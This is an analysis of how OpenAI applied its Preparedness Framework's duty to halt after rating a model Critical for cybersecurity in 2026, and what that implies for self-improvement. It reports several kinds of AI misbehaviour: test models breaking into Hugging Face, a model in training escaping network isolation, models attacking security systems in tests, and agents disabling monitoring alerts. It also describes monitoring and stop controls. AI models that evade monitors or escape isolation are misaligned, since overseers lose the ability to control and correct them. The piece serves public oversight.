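OpenAI has never reported a model at Critical for AI self-improvement, so nobody has seen how it would respond to one. The closest case is in cybersecurity, where the framework's instruction to halt is almost identical. In September 2026, OpenAI gave a Critical cybersecurity rating to Astra, the model it released as GPT-6 Astra.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

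Some outsiders thought an OpenAI model had reached the Critical level by July, when models being tested broke into Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who thought one of the models looked "awfully like" a Critical one. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed, based on a plain reading of the threshold. But he noted that it requires attacks "of all severity levels", and it wasn't clear that those in the break-in qualified. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the rating. It later called Astra its first Critical model and said Astra had no part in the break-in, which implies that it considered the models responsible below the threshold.

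### From "cannot rule out" to release in 27 days

OpenAI announced its suspicion about Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the morning after it reached that conclusion. It began releasing the model less than four weeks later. Much of the work it stopped during that time was reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

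| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | What continued | Safeguards for a Critical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August: OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical | Internal work with Astra that fell short of new security controls | Work with Astra that met them | A list of controls |
| 18 August: OpenAI announces a slowdown | For two weeks, RL training of its latest models meant for release; its largest planned RL run; many Astra and cybersecurity workloads | Smaller training runs and tests, including some with Astra | Stricter requirements, only partly in place |
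| 28 August: restart | Some smaller experimental runs | The large RL run | Requirements for that run in place, according to OpenAI |
| 1 September: Critical rating | No new halt announced | Preparations for release | Safeguards that OpenAI judges sufficient for release |
| 3 September: release begins | General access to the most advanced hacking abilities | Release of the rest | The same safeguards |

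OpenAI never reported stopping all work on Astra. It sorted tasks by how well they met the new controls and let the compliant ones go ahead.

It's also unclear how much the suspected Critical rating had to do with the two-week pause. Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety, and mentions the framework's duty to halt in the same account. But in its September post, OpenAI said the pause came "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" and that it had used the time to harden its training systems. Neither that post nor the August one gives dates, so the pause may have begun before OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical. If so, the pause is weaker evidence of how OpenAI responds to a model reaching a threshold than of how it responds to an accident.

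On a literal reading, the duty to halt didn't apply on 7 August, because being unable to rule out Critical isn't the same as finding that a model has reached it. The framework did call for extra safeguards if OpenAI forecast that Astra would reach Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, and "slow" is a fair description of that duty.

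OpenAI restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra, four days before it made the finding on 1 September, so the rating itself doesn't seem to have stopped anything.

OpenAI can fairly reply that it slowed down early, when doing so was most useful. If it had waited for certainty, it would have trained Astra under weaker controls for another 25 days. A complete halt would also have stopped the work needed to make Astra safer. In August, OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work into its new, more secure systems first. In practice, this partly restored the exception for safety work that it had dropped from the framework in 2025.

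### Had OpenAI specified its Critical safeguards?

The framework doesn't contain a standard for Critical safeguards, so the answer depends on whether OpenAI's blog posts count as one.

Some of what OpenAI published in August is specific. If the system that monitors Astra raises a top-priority alert and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, and a company wouldn't use that much just for show.

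The September post is closer to a statement of what Critical safeguards must achieve. They have to prevent attackers from using Astra to break into hardened systems, and quickly detect and contain the model if it acts without permission. OpenAI said the second requirement applied during development as well as after release.

But it didn't publish the scores that its safeguards had to reach. In a set of tests that used jailbreaks to ask for forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, a big improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%. Someone who made 20 such requests would still get past the model's own refusals once or twice on average, and OpenAI would then have to rely on its other layers of defence. Readers can't tell whether 91.5% met the Critical standard, or whether 85% would have.

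OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems when their assigned task was extremely hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. These results are good evidence about the behaviour behind the July break-in, though a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

OpenAI can therefore reasonably argue that it had specified its safeguards by 1 September, and that the duty to halt never took effect. But within a month, OpenAI wrote the specification, judged it good enough and decided that the company had met it.

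### The pause after 20 September

On 20 September, a model in training got past OpenAI's network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT Home (2026), a Chinese technology site.

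This happened 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large run on the grounds that the new requirements were in place. In August it had said it designed its network controls so that one compromised task or service would not be enough to reach the internet. The incident shows why specifying a safeguard is different from having one that works. If OpenAI had needed only a specification, it could have continued training.

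The September pause is the best evidence that OpenAI would halt. OpenAI says it paused both training and evaluation for its most capable models in general. No new rating required the pause, and the company says it created a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra too. Exame (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that this model had done worse in safety tests.

The framework does not require training to stop after an incident, nor does it set conditions for resuming. OpenAI had to decide both for itself. It has since proposed a better rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, which would require developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to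 operate.

Under such a rule, a run would stop unless somebody had made the case for continuing it, whereas under the framework somebody has to find that a model is Critical before a run has to stop. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the documentation may fall well short of what a nuclear regulator would accept. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

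### The update that didn't come first

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before a model reached Critical, but Astra reached Critical first. On 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework and said it needed a broader approach than the current version. By early December, it had not announced a new version.

OpenAI hasn't technically broken section 4.4, which states only an expectation. It may also have had good reasons to wait. A framework written in mid-August would have missed what OpenAI learned in September. But on 29 October the company did update another major policy, its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports.

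Meanwhile, OpenAI has published what amounts to a revision of the framework in a series of separate posts on monitoring, safety cases, and the rule that frontier training should have no live internet access. These practices may be stricter than anything in the 2025 framework, but it is harder to hold the company to them. Changes to the framework go through the Safety Advisory Group and leadership. OpenAI hasn't said whether it would have to follow the same process to abandon a practice described in a post, or whether it would tell anyone.

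### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI has released a model before when the framework's wording was unclear. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level, and rated it below High for self-improvement.

The framework requires safeguards against misalignment before a model rated High in cybersecurity is used internally on a large scale. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It said its tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had shown no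 such autonomy. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report.

The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column describing the risk. The column listing the required safeguards has no such condition, so the requirement itself is unconditional. OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a safeguard has little purpose if the danger it guards against is absent. But Calvin said the requirement didn't look ambiguous to him, and the Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

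OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It couldn't be sure that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity, so it assumed the model was. It had no definitive test for long-range autonomy either, but it concluded from indirect tests that the model lacked this ability. The Midas Project objected that a less advanced OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

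The dispute arose partly because the 2025 rewrite left long-range autonomy without a threshold. OpenAI could therefore make a safeguard depend on this ability without ever having defined what level of it would count. After the July break-in, in which the models reportedly operated for days, Johnston said they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

If OpenAI reads the duty to halt for self-improvement in the same way, it could more easily avoid halting, because "superhuman", "generational" and "several months" are all vaguer than the sentence about misalignment safeguards.

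### What the law adds

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, gave the complaint legal weight. Nolan explains that the law requires major AI companies to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them, and bars them from making misleading statements about whether they do. Penalties could run into millions of dollars. OpenAI said it was confident it complied. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

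Ignoring a published duty to halt could violate SB 53 as well as embarrass OpenAI. The law also covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, because it defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

But a company can still write a weak framework or change a strong one. Johnston called the law's minimum requirements low, since a developer only has to choose a plan, describe it honestly and follow it. SB 53 therefore gives OpenAI a reason to avoid promises it may not want to keep, which might help explain why some of its strictest new practices are in posts rather than in its framework.

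It is also uncertain which document SB 53 would hold OpenAI to. In February, Nolan described the Preparedness Framework's commitments as legally binding. Since May, OpenAI has had a separate document for its legal obligations, the Frontier Governance Framework. The state might have to show that the duty to halt carried over into that document before it could enforce that duty.

California tried another route on 16 November, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change those practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered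 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also calls the company's safety promises deceptive. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified.

If the state wins, the court's order could affect OpenAI more than a fine would. A fine of a few million dollars would probably cost OpenAI less than delaying a flagship model for a month, but a judge could tell the company what it must do before it trains such a model.

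### What OpenAI has said about self-improvement since

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's leaders publicly went further than the framework does. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote in his essay *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026) that the company strongly expected the current pace of progress to lead to recursive self-improvement. He also thought policies like the Preparedness Framework might have to become mandatory standards. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*, he thought no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", though he didn't announce an immediate slowdown.

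On 21 September, OpenAI wrote that nobody should pursue fully automated AI research until it can be done safely. This is stricter than the framework in one way, because it applies to what a company sets out to build, whereas the duty to halt begins when a model has reached Critical. But OpenAI didn't say how to judge whether the research can be done safely. It is also still working towards an automated AI researcher, which it wants to use for alignment research while people stay involved, as Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*. A company could move gradually from that goal to full automation by asking people to approve fewer and fewer decisions.

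In a second essay, on 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a common limit on capability and stay below it until they can monitor their models better. Exame reports that he would measure progress partly by perplexity. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the prediction error fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He didn't propose that range as the limit.

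A number like this is much easier to apply than "superhuman research scientist", but it measures something else. It can miss gains from training after the first stage, including better step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology site, also points out that outsiders can't check the figures because they come from code that only OpenAI has.

News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control by building it. Their essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, was published on 30 November. They want the first limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. InfoCom notes that they left open how anyone would enforce that limit.

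Pachocki also claims that OpenAI's faster progress in 2026 came mainly from long-term investment in research and computing power, and only to a lesser extent from automation. He may well be right, but the framework's lagging indicator counts only acceleration that a model causes. If OpenAI credits most of the gain to those investments, it could reach five times the 2024 pace and still conclude that no model was Critical.

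### What carries over to self-improvement

The most useful precedent from August is that OpenAI acted when it couldn't rule out Critical. If it did the same for self-improvement, it would slow down as soon as a model might be a superhuman researcher, without waiting months to see whether a fivefold pace lasted. But the framework doesn't require this, and the evidence would be less clear. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks, while OpenAI has no comparable test for a superhuman scientist.

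OpenAI also now has better means of stopping work. IT Home reports that the company's Control Room system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, though this doesn't show whether OpenAI would give the order.

The way OpenAI sorted its work in August is less suitable for self-improvement. In cybersecurity, much of the danger depends on which systems a model can reach, so a well-isolated training run is fairly safe. But a research model could design a far more capable successor while staying inside its sandbox and obeying every restriction. Even with its controls working, OpenAI would then have the rapid acceleration that the Critical threshold is supposed to guard against.

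Letting smaller runs continue would cause the same problem, because researchers often test new training methods on small models first. If OpenAI held back its largest run but let an automated researcher carry out 1,000 small experiments, the researcher might use the pause to find a way to make the large run twice as efficient.

Monitoring would matter more, because OpenAI would need to know whether it could trust the research. The autumn's evidence on monitoring is discouraging. Bonta's lawsuit refers to an October report in which OpenAI said that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Pachocki says that reading a model's reasoning is becoming less useful as models get better at manipulating that reasoning.

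OpenAI would also lose more progress in a halt. It held back parts of its work with Astra for three weeks, from 7 to 28 August. If a company is moving at five times the 2024 pace, three weeks of progress equals 15 weeks at the old rate. The faster pace makes a halt more valuable for safety, because oversight has more to catch up on, but also harder for OpenAI to accept while rivals continue.

Finally, outsiders would find it harder to tell that anything had happened. The July break-in had a victim outside OpenAI, and it led to independent investigations and a lawsuit. If a model took over OpenAI's research, the public might not find out until the company released the results. New agreements with four outside evaluators could help. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run, and the evaluators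 may get access to unreleased models, source code and researchers. With that access, METR might see whether OpenAI had stopped a run. But its announced task doesn't include deciding whether a model has reached Critical for self-improvement, and OpenAI hasn't agreed to halt if METR says it should.
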